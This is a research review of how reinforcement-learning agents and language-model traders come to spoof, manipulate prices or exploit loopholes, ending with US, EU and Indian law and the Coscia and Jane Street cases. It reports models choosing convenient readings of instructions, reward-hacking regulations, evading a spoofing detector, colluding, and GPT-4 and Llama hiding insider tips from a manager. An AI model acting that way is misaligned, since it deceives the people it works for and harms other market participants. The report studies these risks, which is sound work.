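|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing rule | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| Unrestricted learner, steered by re-ranking its actions | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |
| Unrestricted learner, steered by reducing its rewards | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |

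The unrestricted learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, mostly at the expense of the order-book traders. The table shows its profit with bids of 2,500 shares, but the learner earned the most, $120,997 a day, with bids of 1,500 shares, and only $23,644 with bids of 750. On rare days it lost very large sums, probably because another trader filled bids it would otherwise have cancelled.

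This is good evidence that an agent can assemble spoofing from ordinary actions. Nobody rewarded it for posting false bids, and it had to learn for itself the order in which to bid, sell and cancel. But before training the agent, Byrd checked that a spoofing rule built from the same actions would make money. He also gave the agent a connection to the exchange over 600 times as fast as any order-book trader's, and let it refresh its bid in a single action, which makes it easier to keep a false bid near the market without letting it trade.

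His averages also show that the agent's reward measured little of its effect on the market. With bids of 1,500 shares, the ten order-book traders together lost about $5.0 million a day. The agent made $121,000, or 2.4% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, who gained a few thousand dollars each. Byrd suggests that the order-book traders had previously been profiting from these traders and no longer could. The agent had no reason to prefer a strategy that made the same $121,000 with less disruption.

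### Steering the agent away, and what it cost

Byrd trained his spoofing recogniser on 2.6 million sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, about 3% of which came from a hand-coded spoofer. For each step, the final version used only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. In tests, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

He then used it during training in two ways. The simpler one reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

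Reduced reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

If a sequence that scored 0.75 ended in a $100 profit, the agent received the $100 but learned as if it had made only $25.

The other method changed how the agent chose its next action. The agent normally picks actions at random, with higher odds for those it values more. Byrd added each possible action to the agent's recent history, scored the result with the recogniser, and multiplied the action's value by one minus that score. For example, if two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the recogniser gives that action a score of 0.9 and the other a score of zero, its value falls to 0.2, and the agent chooses it only 31% of the time. As a side effect, a suspicious action with a negative value becomes more attractive, because the multiplication moves its value closer to zero.

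Both methods cut the recogniser's score to less than a tenth of its earlier level, and the enormous losses disappeared. The steered agents earned about two thirds less than the unrestricted learner in the table, but this gap depends heavily on the size of the bids. Their profit was more than 80% below the best result of $120,997. However, an unrestricted learner with bids of 750 shares earned only about $1,800 a day more than the better of the two steered agents.

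It is also unclear how honest the steered agents were. They earned roughly 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the nine slower order-book traders each lost about 47 times as much to them as to the restricted learner. Some of the extra profit may have come from legitimate trading, because the steered agents could post bids, unlike the honest rule and the restricted learner. But in learning to avoid the recogniser's warnings, they may also have found ways of misleading other traders that its examples didn't cover, since those all came from variants of one hand-written strategy. Or they may still have spoofed occasionally, as a low average score can include a few very high ones.

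Byrd acknowledges that he defines spoofing as a high score from the recogniser, and that this kind of guidance can prevent only what the recogniser detects. The score is also a proxy, so an agent that trains against it can game it too. Byrd could have checked for this by having people examine the steered agents' orders, or by scoring the orders with a second recogniser not used in training.

### Tolerance for inventory risk

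Byrd's agent cared only about money. A market maker usually also wants to avoid holding too many shares, and Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that this preference affects whether her program will learn to manipulate. Their market maker wants to maximise the total, over time, of

Change in wealth − α × (shares held)²

with later amounts counting for less. The number α is her aversion to inventory risk. If α is high, each additional share bothers her a great deal.

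Her program observes how many shares she holds and whether the best prices in the order book are buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can post a small or large order on either side, trade at once, or do nothing. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a later version of the model, estimates from Nasdaq data how often orders fill in each state of the book. In Cisco shares, for example, a sell order at the best ask filled within half a second about 0.4% of the time when the book was sell-heavy and 2.0% when it was buy-heavy.

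Suppose the maker holds two shares and the book is sell-heavy. If she offers one for sale, it has a 0.4% chance of selling in the next half-second. She could instead post a large bid, which the program cancels before the next step. If the bid makes the book buy-heavy, her next offer has a 2.0% chance of selling. But somebody might trade with the large bid, leaving her with three shares and raising the penalty for holding them from 4α to 9α. She will therefore choose this over a safer way to sell only if her α is low enough.

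This is why the program manipulates more often as the maker becomes more tolerant of inventory risk. Above a certain α, it never manipulates when she has shares to sell or buy back. The program's owner would probably choose α for ordinary risk management, and might not know that the choice also determines whether the program spoofs. A narrower quoted spread shrinks the range of α in which manipulation pays, because the maker gains less by waiting for somebody to take her order instead of trading at once.

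Sometimes the maker even wants her large bid to trade. She then buys at the bid and can quickly sell at the ask, because the book is still buy-heavy. García Arenas classes this as manipulation but uses the word "spoofing" only when the maker prefers that nobody trades with the large order.

Cartea and colleagues stress that they never gave the program an action that spoofs, and that manipulation comes from harmless actions in a particular sequence. Each order is harmless on its own, but their program still had more help than Byrd's, because its available actions already included an order with no honest purpose. The model lets at most one share of a large order trade and always cancels the rest, so a large order earns no more than a small one at the moment it is posted, and its only advantage is that it tilts the book. The program still had to discover when to use that advantage.

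The main results also come from calculation rather than training. García Arenas derives conditions under which the best possible strategy includes manipulation, so any algorithm good enough to find it will manipulate. This result doesn't depend on the quirks of one learning method, and it agrees with the point Krakovna and colleagues make about specification gaming, that the fault lies in the objective. But a real program with limited data may never find the best strategy.

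The basic conditions on fill rates held for all six Nasdaq stocks in the study, at every time step García Arenas tried. He also had to assume that a large order usually tilts the book for long enough to matter. For the result to hold in Cisco and Intel, the order must do this at least 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the time step. In most of the other stocks, 50% to 80% is enough. The study doesn't measure how often a real order would succeed.

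García Arenas trained programs in an extension with two market makers. When both learned while trading in the same market, they came to coordinate. In a simulation based on Cisco shares, with half-second steps and both makers starting with four shares, the more risk-averse maker never manipulated in 50 steps, while the other did so about 15 times. One maker could benefit from the tilt the other had produced. In related simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, AI speculators learned to sustain collusive profits without any agreement or communication.

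### Moving the price with real trades

An agent can also manipulate a price by trading, without posting any false orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a market that consists of two formulas:

Change in price = θ × |v|^0.1 + random noise

Price of the agent's own trade = previous price + κ × v

The quantity the agent buys is v, which is negative when the agent sells, making the first term of the price change negative too. The exponent of 0.1 means that a trade 15 times as large moves the price only 1.3 times as much. If the agent buys one unit in each of 15 steps and then sells all 15 at once, the purchases raise the price by 15θ but the sale lowers it by only 1.3θ. An agent can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and sell near the top. The second formula limits the profit, because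 the agent gets a worse price on a large sale.

The agent had 21 steps to trade and had to finish with no holdings. It observed its holdings, the time and the price. Over 500 practice rounds, it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

In 1,000 test rounds, this strategy made a statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of price volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers had based on Microsoft shares, neither this strategy nor the ones they had calculated with full knowledge of the formulas made a significant profit. The opportunity still exists in theory, but price noise makes it hard to detect. At the average gain they measured, it would have taken about 6,000 rounds to tell the agent's profit from luck.

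More surprisingly, the agent sometimes beat a conventional method that was given the form of the equations but had to estimate θ, κ and the exponent from data. At the middle level of volatility, the conventional method lost money with data from 500 orders and made a small profit with 5,000, but still less than the agent. Errors in its estimates led it to the wrong trades, while the agent didn't estimate the formulas at all. At the lowest volatility, the conventional method did better than the agent with data from 5,000 orders. So an agent can exploit the way its orders move prices even if the firm using it doesn't understand the effect.

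The word "discover" in the title is somewhat too strong. The training reward added the value of the agent's purchases when it should have subtracted it. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold during the first 20 steps instead. Both directions are equally profitable in this market, so the profits in the tests are still valid. But the reward formula determined which direction the agent chose, and the agent closed its position at the end because the rules required it to.

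This market also has no other traders who could stop buying or become suspicious. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta that did include other traders. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-performing strategies. It found a pump-and-dump pattern, in which a trader drives up the price and then sells, by exploiting simulated traders who bought when prices rose. Work by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues in 2026 also concerns AI speculators that exploit trend-following investors.

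### Would real traders keep falling for it?

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that the victims are too easy to exploit. With bids of 1,500 shares, Byrd's agent cost each of the nine slower order-book traders an average of about $547,000 a day, yet they kept using the same forecasting rule. A real firm would have changed its program or switched it off. If the agent's profit depends on opponents who never learn, the experiments may be a poor guide to markets where the other traders learn too.

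Researchers can't study how agents learn to spoof by training them on recordings of real trading. The traders in a recording have already acted and can't react to a false bid, so spoofing would have no effect. Byrd used simulated traders because they can respond. But the researcher then has to decide how they respond, and the agent's success at spoofing depends on that decision.

García Arenas has a partial answer, because his fill rates come from real markets. Traders on Nasdaq did sell more when the book was sell-heavy and buy more when it was buy-heavy. He also cites a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that imbalance is a key input to trading algorithms. But the same survey found that these algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, so distorting one of them may not fool the algorithms so easily. Also, a book is often buy-heavy because many people already want to buy.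 One that is buy-heavy because of a single short-lived order may attract fewer buyers than the Nasdaq figures suggest.

García Arenas accepts that fill rates may change once other traders respond to the algorithm. He replies that anyone can estimate them again and check whether his conditions still hold. That test is useful to an exchange or a trading firm, but it doesn't show whether the opportunity would survive those responses.

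In most settings of Wang and Wellman's simulations, described in the previous section, the spoofer could still mislead some traders after they had all had the chance to change strategy. This is the best evidence that manipulation might persist when other traders adapt to it. However, the spoofer followed a fixed rule, so no agent was learning to spoof while the others learned to defend themselves.

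Actual spoofing cases also make the behavior of the simulated victims more plausible. Sarao allegedly used his layering program on more than 400 days, so other traders had plenty of time to adapt, and evidently not all of them did. Spoofers can therefore fool traders in real markets for years, though probably not as easily or completely as in Byrd's simulated market.

The simulators also leave out enforcement and the financial cost of mistakes in training. In Byrd's market and the one built by Tsaknaki and colleagues, no exchange investigates suspicious orders and no broker closes the agent's account. An agent that learned by trial and error in a live market would have to lose real money before it found a profitable way to spoof, and the rare but enormous losses of Byrd's agent suggest that learning this way could be expensive.

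### Liquidity scores and live markets

None of these agents was rewarded for liquidity. Byrd's agent maximised profit after message charges, the market maker's program maximised wealth minus a penalty for inventory, and the other two aimed for growth or cash. This literature seems to lack experiments that reward a learning agent for a narrow spread, displayed depth or uptime, and then check what outside traders pay. The evidence on how agents treat liquidity targets is therefore indirect.

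False bids count toward displayed depth, so an exchange that paid for depth would have been paying Byrd's agent to spoof. We can also work out roughly what a depth payment would do in the model by Cartea and colleagues, where a large order earns more than a small one only by tilting the book. With a payment for displayed size, a large order would earn more every time, on either side of the book, and the program would post large orders more often. Some of them would be on the side where it was actually trying to trade, so the payment wouldn't necessarily increase manipulation. But the program would still cancel nearly all of each large order before anyone could trade with it, so hardly any of the depth it was paid for would be available.

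An agent that earns a liquidity score might also have an easier task than one that must make a profit. Spoofing is profitable only if other traders react, whereas an agent can collect a payment for displayed depth as long as the exchange counts its orders. The objection about naive victims would then be much weaker, because the agent would be exploiting a published formula rather than somebody's judgement. No experiment has yet tested this reasoning, and a payment formula with a minimum order age or a trading requirement would make the task harder.

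There appears to be no publicly documented case of an agent learning by itself to manipulate a live market. In the cases described so far, people chose the strategy. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that learned manipulation doesn't happen, because trading firms rarely publish how their programs work or what the programs learned in training. An exchange sees a program's orders but not how it came to place them, so a spoofing rule that an agent learned would look the same as one that somebody wrote.

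## Do language models exploit ambiguous instructions and rules?

The learning agents in the previous section each had a formula for their reward. A trading program can also run on a large language model, which is trained on text to generate text, and its owner can type an instruction such as "keep this token liquid". This could mean a narrow spread, a deep order book or a lot of volume, so the model has to choose an interpretation before it can place an order.

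Suppose the owner adds "and spend as little of our money as possible". Useful quotes risk losing that money to informed traders, whereas on an exchange with almost no fees, trading between two of the owner's accounts produces volume for almost nothing. It is now convenient to read "liquid" as "heavily traded". An agent that chooses this reading because it is convenient is exploiting the ambiguity, but an agent that simply misunderstands "liquid" this way would place the same orders.

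### Giving away one gold ring

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested 14 models on conflicts like this one, though not in trading. In the first experiment, a model held objects such as gold rings and had to keep as many as possible, but also hand them over on request. A user asked for "some". Giving one ring literally satisfies the request, but people who ask for some rings nearly always want more than one.

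Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models usually gave more. Price made no difference to the models that exploited the word, although the researchers had expected models to give more when the objects were cheap.

To check whether the models had misunderstood the request, the researchers left out the instruction to keep the objects and asked whether the user wanted one or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini and all the other models except three small ones answered "more than one" every time. Llama's written reasoning also suggests that it hadn't misunderstood. When a user asked for "some" pencils, it described "some" as ambiguous and chose the smallest possible number, because that met the request and kept the most pencils.

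The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the words are grouped. In one card game, a card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had a letter H. Any other card earned 90. The model held a heart-shaped black card with an H and had to get as many points as it could. The card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if a card must also be diamond-shaped to earn 10.

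Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that it should get 10. It then noted that it had to get the maximum, looked for another valid interpretation, and claimed 90.

The researchers also ran each question with the points swapped. A model that always read the rule the same way would average 50 on their scale, where 100 means always taking the higher number. Claude scored 69.8, Gemini 59.7, GPT-4o 55.3 and Qwen-2.5-72B 54.0. None of the other ten scored significantly above 50. They included Llama-3.1-70B, which had often exploited "some", so a model that exploits one kind of ambiguity may miss another.

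A version about tax law is harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-72B chose the lower tax rate more often than any other model, but when the researchers asked which rate the government would prefer, it also picked the lower one 96% of the time. Several models argued that high taxes can reduce revenue. If a model believed the government preferred the lower rate, choosing that rate wasn't exploiting the law against the government's wishes.

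The last experiment used 36 everyday stories from Sophie Bridgers and colleagues' research on people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in a printer, and the worker can add a single sheet. Bridgers and colleagues had found that people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. The models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

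### Regulations as training exercises

The models in these experiments weren't being trained on the task. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model earns rewards for doing well under a set of rules. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They also invented 20 regulations with planted loopholes and wrote a second version of each, set in a fictional world such as a magical academy, for a total of 72 exercises.

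The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw the rules and how it would be scored, and wrote a plan in ordinary language. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions and calculated their score. The reward for a plan that obeyed the rules was

Reward = validity + rank

Validity was 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't. Rank ran from 0 to 1, depending on how the plan compared with the others in its round. A plan that broke any fix in force earned nothing. After each round, the system wrote new fixes for the loopholes that had worked, and the model tried again under the stricter rules. The model wrote six plans a round for ten rounds.

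On the real regulations, the plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had closed. About 91% of the plans matched at least one historical fix. Gemini did the matching, and human reviewers agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Four other models trained the same way found 46% to 52% of the loopholes.

Training contributed less than the title suggests. When the untrained model wrote 60 plans for each real regulation in one go, it found 54% of the loopholes. On the fictional regulations it found 61%, compared with 52% for the trained model. A prompt that described the rules and the scoring was evidently enough to make it find many loopholes. It may have read about the real loopholes in its original training text, but that can't explain its results on the fictional regulations.

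One of the real regulations was SEC Rule 10b5-1, which lets company insiders sell shares under a plan arranged in advance. Some insiders had exploited it by setting up plans when they already had inside information. The trained model found 40% of the loopholes in this rule, compared with 80% in a tax exercise and 90% in one on bankruptcy. None of the regulations named in the paper covers quoting duties, spoofing or exchange rewards. The closest parallels are in the list of loophole types that the invented rules were based on, such as firms improving a count instead of their work. The list includes an online seller that ships empty parcels to generate tracking records, much as a market maker can post quotes that nobody will trade with.

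Liu and colleagues tried several safeguards:

- Making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found.
- Of four changes to the training method, tested on three regulations, the best was to make the plans less random. It reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%.
- The model often refused when told to "hack this system", but hardly ever when told to maximise its score.
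- When asked to review the loopholes it had found, the model recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.
- Over 100 rounds on five regulations, new fixes didn't stop the discoveries. Many fixes blocked a particular wording, and later plans used the same trick in more compliant language.

The refusals suggest that a trading agent can't be relied on to turn down manipulative work, because an instruction like "Keep this token liquid" contains nothing that a model would refuse.

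### Language models as traders

In the best-known trading experiment, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received a tip about a merger, traded on it, and hid the tip from its manager. Smaller models have since done the same. In a later run of this scenario, reported in *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its private reasoning that its report should leave out the inside information. When the manager followed up, the model said it had used only public data. The paper classes this as concealment by omission, although the model's answer was false.

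Current models also break trading rules they have been given. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models trade under five sets of rules, including limits on daily price moves and bans on reselling shares the same day. The simulated exchange rejected about 8% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra and nearly 12% of those from Claude Fable and Kimi K3 for breaking a trading rule.

The exchange rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it described a cautious one. Prices differed between these sessions, so the description may not account for the whole gap. Telling the models to avoid detection had no consistent effect.

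In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. It may have interpreted the rule in its own favor, since the sale would have locked in a profit, or it may have failed to apply the rule to its own order. We can't tell which from one example.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this report's subject by testing two Claude models as market makers in a simulated order book. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model saw the book and its own orders and could place new ones. Its task was to quote on both sides without building up a large position. The researchers' software checked for self-trades and several order patterns that resemble spoofing.

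The study found only self-trades. With no check to block them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 3 of 240 sessions. Nobody was paying for volume, so the models gained nothing from these trades. Most likely, the models carelessly posted new quotes that crossed old ones they had left in the book. The reminder's apparent effect is consistent with either carelessness or dishonesty, because a reminder could make a careless trader more careful or deter a dishonest one. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so there is no written reasoning to examine.

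Agents can also manipulate a market together. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) examined language-model sellers in simulated markets where buyers and sellers both post prices. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, according to a review, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Some models were more prone to collusion than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour.

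Another program can also use a language model for manipulation. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a reinforcement learning trader that chose how positive or negative a social media post about a stock should be. A small Llama model then wrote the post, and another simulated trader bought or sold based on the mood of the posts it saw. The learning trader was rewarded for the change in the value of its holdings, and it learned to increase this reward by manipulating the mood of its posts. The language model did not have to interpret an ambiguous instruction, because its prompt specified the attitude to take toward the stock.

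### Misunderstanding, convenience or training

An agent told to "keep this token liquid" may trade with itself because it misunderstood the instruction, because it understood the instruction but chose the convenient reading, or because it learned in training that volume earns a reward. Three tests should give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Asked separately what the owner meant | When useful quotes become cheaper than volume | The same model before that training |
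|---|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood | Wrong answer | Still produces volume | Probably makes the same mistake |
| It chose the convenient reading | Right answer | Switches to quotes | May already do this |
| Training rewarded volume | Often the right answer | May go on producing volume | Doesn't favour volume |

The explanations can overlap, since training may teach a model to look for convenient readings in general.

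Changing which reading benefits the model is the most informative test, because it relies on the model's behavior rather than its explanations. Choi and colleagues did this in the card game, where Claude's score of 69.8 is good evidence of exploitation because a fixed misreading would have scored 50. In the experiment with "some", the model always had a reason to give little. The separate question about the user's wishes makes misunderstanding unlikely, but a version in which the model had to give away as many objects as possible would have been a stronger check.

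When a model is asked what it understood, its answer may not reflect what it considered when it acted. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model is told to pick a secret number and reply only "done". If it later says the number was 7, it may have chosen 7 only when asked. Similarly, a model can correctly explain what "some" means when asked, without having considered the meaning when it gave away one ring. Choi and colleagues also caution that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

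Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single bad answer may be one the model rarely gives. But Llama gave bad answers in 318 of 480 trials, which is too many to dismiss as rare.

Shkolnikov also objects to treating such behaviour as the model's own scheme when the prompt supplied the goal. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers wrote the role, the pressure and the tip. The objection also applies to the gold rings, since the researchers told the model to keep as many as it could. The objection is fair about where the motive came from, but the owner of a trading agent still has reason to worry, because the owner will also give it a budget or a profit target.

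Researchers have to compare a model before and after training to find out whether training is responsible. Liu and colleagues did this for their own training, which added only modestly to what the model already found. It is much harder to tell whether a model's original training rewarded literal compliance, because outsiders rarely have access to the earlier versions or the rewards used in training.

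### How far this carries over to order books

The text experiments show that some models can identify both what the user meant and a more convenient reading, and still act on the convenient one. They don't show how often a trading agent would do this. Choi and colleagues deliberately included each ambiguity and gave the model a goal that conflicted directly with the user's request. The model answered once, without feedback. A market maker makes hundreds of decisions, sees which ones lose money, and faces traders who react. These conditions could give the agent more chances to find an exploit, or make the exploit unprofitable. The models in that study are also several generations old.

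The trading experiments have the opposite limitation. Nandi and colleagues used recent models and a real order book mechanism, but their instructions were clear and nothing rewarded the appearance of liquidity. The lack of spoofing alerts is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave with an ambiguous target and a tight budget. *ReguSim* had no order book, and the models' orders didn't move the price, so the models couldn't have manipulated it. None of these experiments took place in a live market, and none gave a language model an ambiguous liquidity target and then measured what outside traders paid.

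Another problem with simulated markets made up only of language models is that a trick that works on these traders may fail on people, and vice versa. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put models into a classic laboratory market in which human traders tend to produce price bubbles. The models traded more uniformly than people and didn't reliably produce large bubbles.

Speed probably affects which exploits a language model can use. A model that decides once a minute, as in *TradeGauntlet*, is too slow to keep a false bid just out of reach in a fast market. But it could trade between two accounts, or leave large orders at the greatest distance that still earns a reward, since neither requires quick reactions. It could also write a faster program to trade for it.

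## When is it market manipulation, and whose intent counts?

A market maker and a spoofer can each cancel a large bid a moment after selling, but in the United States only the spoofer breaks the law, because of what he meant to do with the bid when he posted it. European rules give more weight to the false signal an order sends. Both approaches usually lead to the same result when a person writes the trading program, because his instructions show what he wanted. The results can differ when a program has learned its strategy by itself and its owner told it only to make a profit.

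### What each rule requires

US law treats derivatives and securities separately. For futures and other derivatives, the Commodity Exchange Act has banned spoofing since 2010, and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must already intend to cancel when he places the order, and the CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) noted for a federal appeal court that prosecutors don't have to show that the spoofer manipulated the market. The Act also bans wash sales, but doesn't define them.

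The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares and options on shares, and has no specific ban on spoofing. Section 9(a)(2) forbids a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Section 9(a)(1) forbids wash trades made for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading. Under either section, it isn't enough that the trader could have foreseen the effect on others.

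Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the same Act, covers fraud and deception in connection with buying or selling securities. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that it requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Federal appeal courts have since also accepted recklessness, which they usually define as an extreme departure from ordinary care by a defendant who knew of the danger of misleading people or could hardly have missed it. The CFTC's similar fraud rule for derivatives also covers recklessness. The SEC has used both section 9(a)(2) and Rule 10b-5 against people who layered false orders in shares.

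Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. It also covers behaviour that holds a price at an artificial level. The article explicitly includes placing, changing and cancelling orders through algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, when this sends a false signal or makes genuine orders harder to identify. A trader has a defence if he had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. This part of the article doesn't mention intent. A separate 2014 directive requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional.

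The United Kingdom kept Article 12 when it left the EU, so its civil test is nearly the same, but later EU changes don't apply in Britain, such as the 2024 amendment under which some national regulators will exchange order data. The criminal law also differs, because the UK never joined the 2014 directive. Under the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to create an impression about the market or the price. If he did so for gain, it can be enough that he was also reckless about whether the impression was false.

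### The Coscia case

Futures trader Michael Coscia spoofed for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. In one round of copper trading, he offered to sell five contracts at 32755, or $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market. He then posted large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Somebody bought his five contracts. To buy them back, he bid for five at 32750 and posted offers to sell 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. As soon as his small bid filled, the program cancelled the large offers.

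The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so he gained $62.50 on five contracts. He did this tens of thousands of times in various futures, placed more than 450,000 large orders, and made $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled a large order in any of three situations:

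- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds
- part of the large order had filled
- the small order on the other side had filled completely

Under these conditions, a large order has almost no chance of filling completely. It expires at the time limit if nobody trades with it, and the program withdraws the rest once part of it trades.

The trading records matched Park's account. The jury saw figures from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the charged trades took place, and from the Intercontinental Exchange.

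| | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Number placed, Intercontinental Exchange | 6,782 | 24,814 |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders this ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. He said Coscia was the only trader he had looked at from that period who canceled small and large orders at very different rates.

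Coscia said he had noticed that people traded more when one side of the order book was larger than the other. When CFTC lawyers asked why his program protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." His lawyers argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade with them, and other traders had done so in thousands of transactions. They also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing clearly distinguished him from them.

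The appeal court rejected both arguments. Ripple compared Coscia's orders with a stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order, which must trade in full immediately or not at all. Traders want both to execute if their conditions are met. Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid execution, and the few that filled didn't change what he had intended for the rest. The court thought no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but a reasonable jury could easily infer intent from all of it together. In August 2017 it upheld his conviction for spoofing and commodities fraud, and his three-year prison sentence.

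Coscia's case was unusually easy to prove because he had told a programmer what he wanted and the programmer testified. The fill rates alone would have been strong evidence against him, but they showed only what the program did, and the jury needed a reason to believe that a person had intended that.

### Jane Street's trades in India

Intent is harder to infer when a trader lets all his orders fill. In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, with real purchases and sales. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the firm allegedly bought large quantities of the index's shares and futures to hold the index up, while building a position in index options that would gain if the index fell. SEBI says the firm then sold what it had bought.

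The final payment on an index option depends on the level of the index when the option expires. A trader can therefore lose money trading the index's shares and still profit overall. For example, he might lose $1 million on the shares because his buying raises their prices and his selling lowers them, but earn $5 million on his options, for a net profit of $4 million.

SEBI's order concerned 21 days on which options expired. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that from January 2023 to March 2025, the Jane Street group made about 444 billion rupees on index options and lost about 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI treated 48.4 billion rupees, roughly $565 million, as unlawful gains and barred four companies in the group from the market until they deposited that amount.

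Jane Street denied manipulation before the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). In 2025 it had told staff that its trades were ordinary index arbitrage. When options imply a higher index than the share prices do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and bets against the index through options, profiting as the two prices converge. SEBI describes the same trades. An honest arbitrageur may also lose on the shares and gain on the options, so Jane Street's losses on shares are weak evidence of manipulation.

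The relative size of the two positions is more informative. An arbitrageur's option position should roughly match his shares, because the shares protect him if the index rises. SEBI alleged that Jane Street's option positions were several times as large as its share purchases. If this is correct, arbitrage doesn't explain the whole position, but a trader may also bet on a falling index for honest reasons. SEBI still has to show that the share purchases were part of a plan to profit from the options.

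Jane Street also relies on two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had influenced the index to benefit its options. By the firm's account, the reviews covered 16 and 17 months of the 27-month period in SEBI's order, so they support its defence but don't show what happened in the remaining months. The firm wants to know why SEBI opened another investigation, and says a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates led to it.

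The latest dispute is over what evidence SEBI must share. Jane Street asked for order records showing times, prices, quantities and the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that it had handed over everything it had relied on so far, and that those traders' identities were irrelevant because it wasn't alleging collusion. That is a reasonable answer about the identities, but exact times and prices could help show whether Jane Street's purchases moved the index. The tribunal reserved its decision on the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. The tribunal hasn't ruled on whether the firm manipulated anything, and SEBI's order is only interim.

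SEBI may not have to prove intent in the way a US prosecutor would. India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that SEBI's rules on fraudulent trading don't require a guilty mind. But when the trades are real, it is hard to tell manipulation from aggressive trading without asking what the trades were for. US courts disagree about whether a manipulative purpose alone can make an otherwise ordinary trade illegal.

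### Four cases under the same tests

The table applies the rules to four cases from the earlier sections. The results for the first three are only expectations based on the rules' wording, because small differences in the facts could change them. No court appears to have ruled on the fourth yet.

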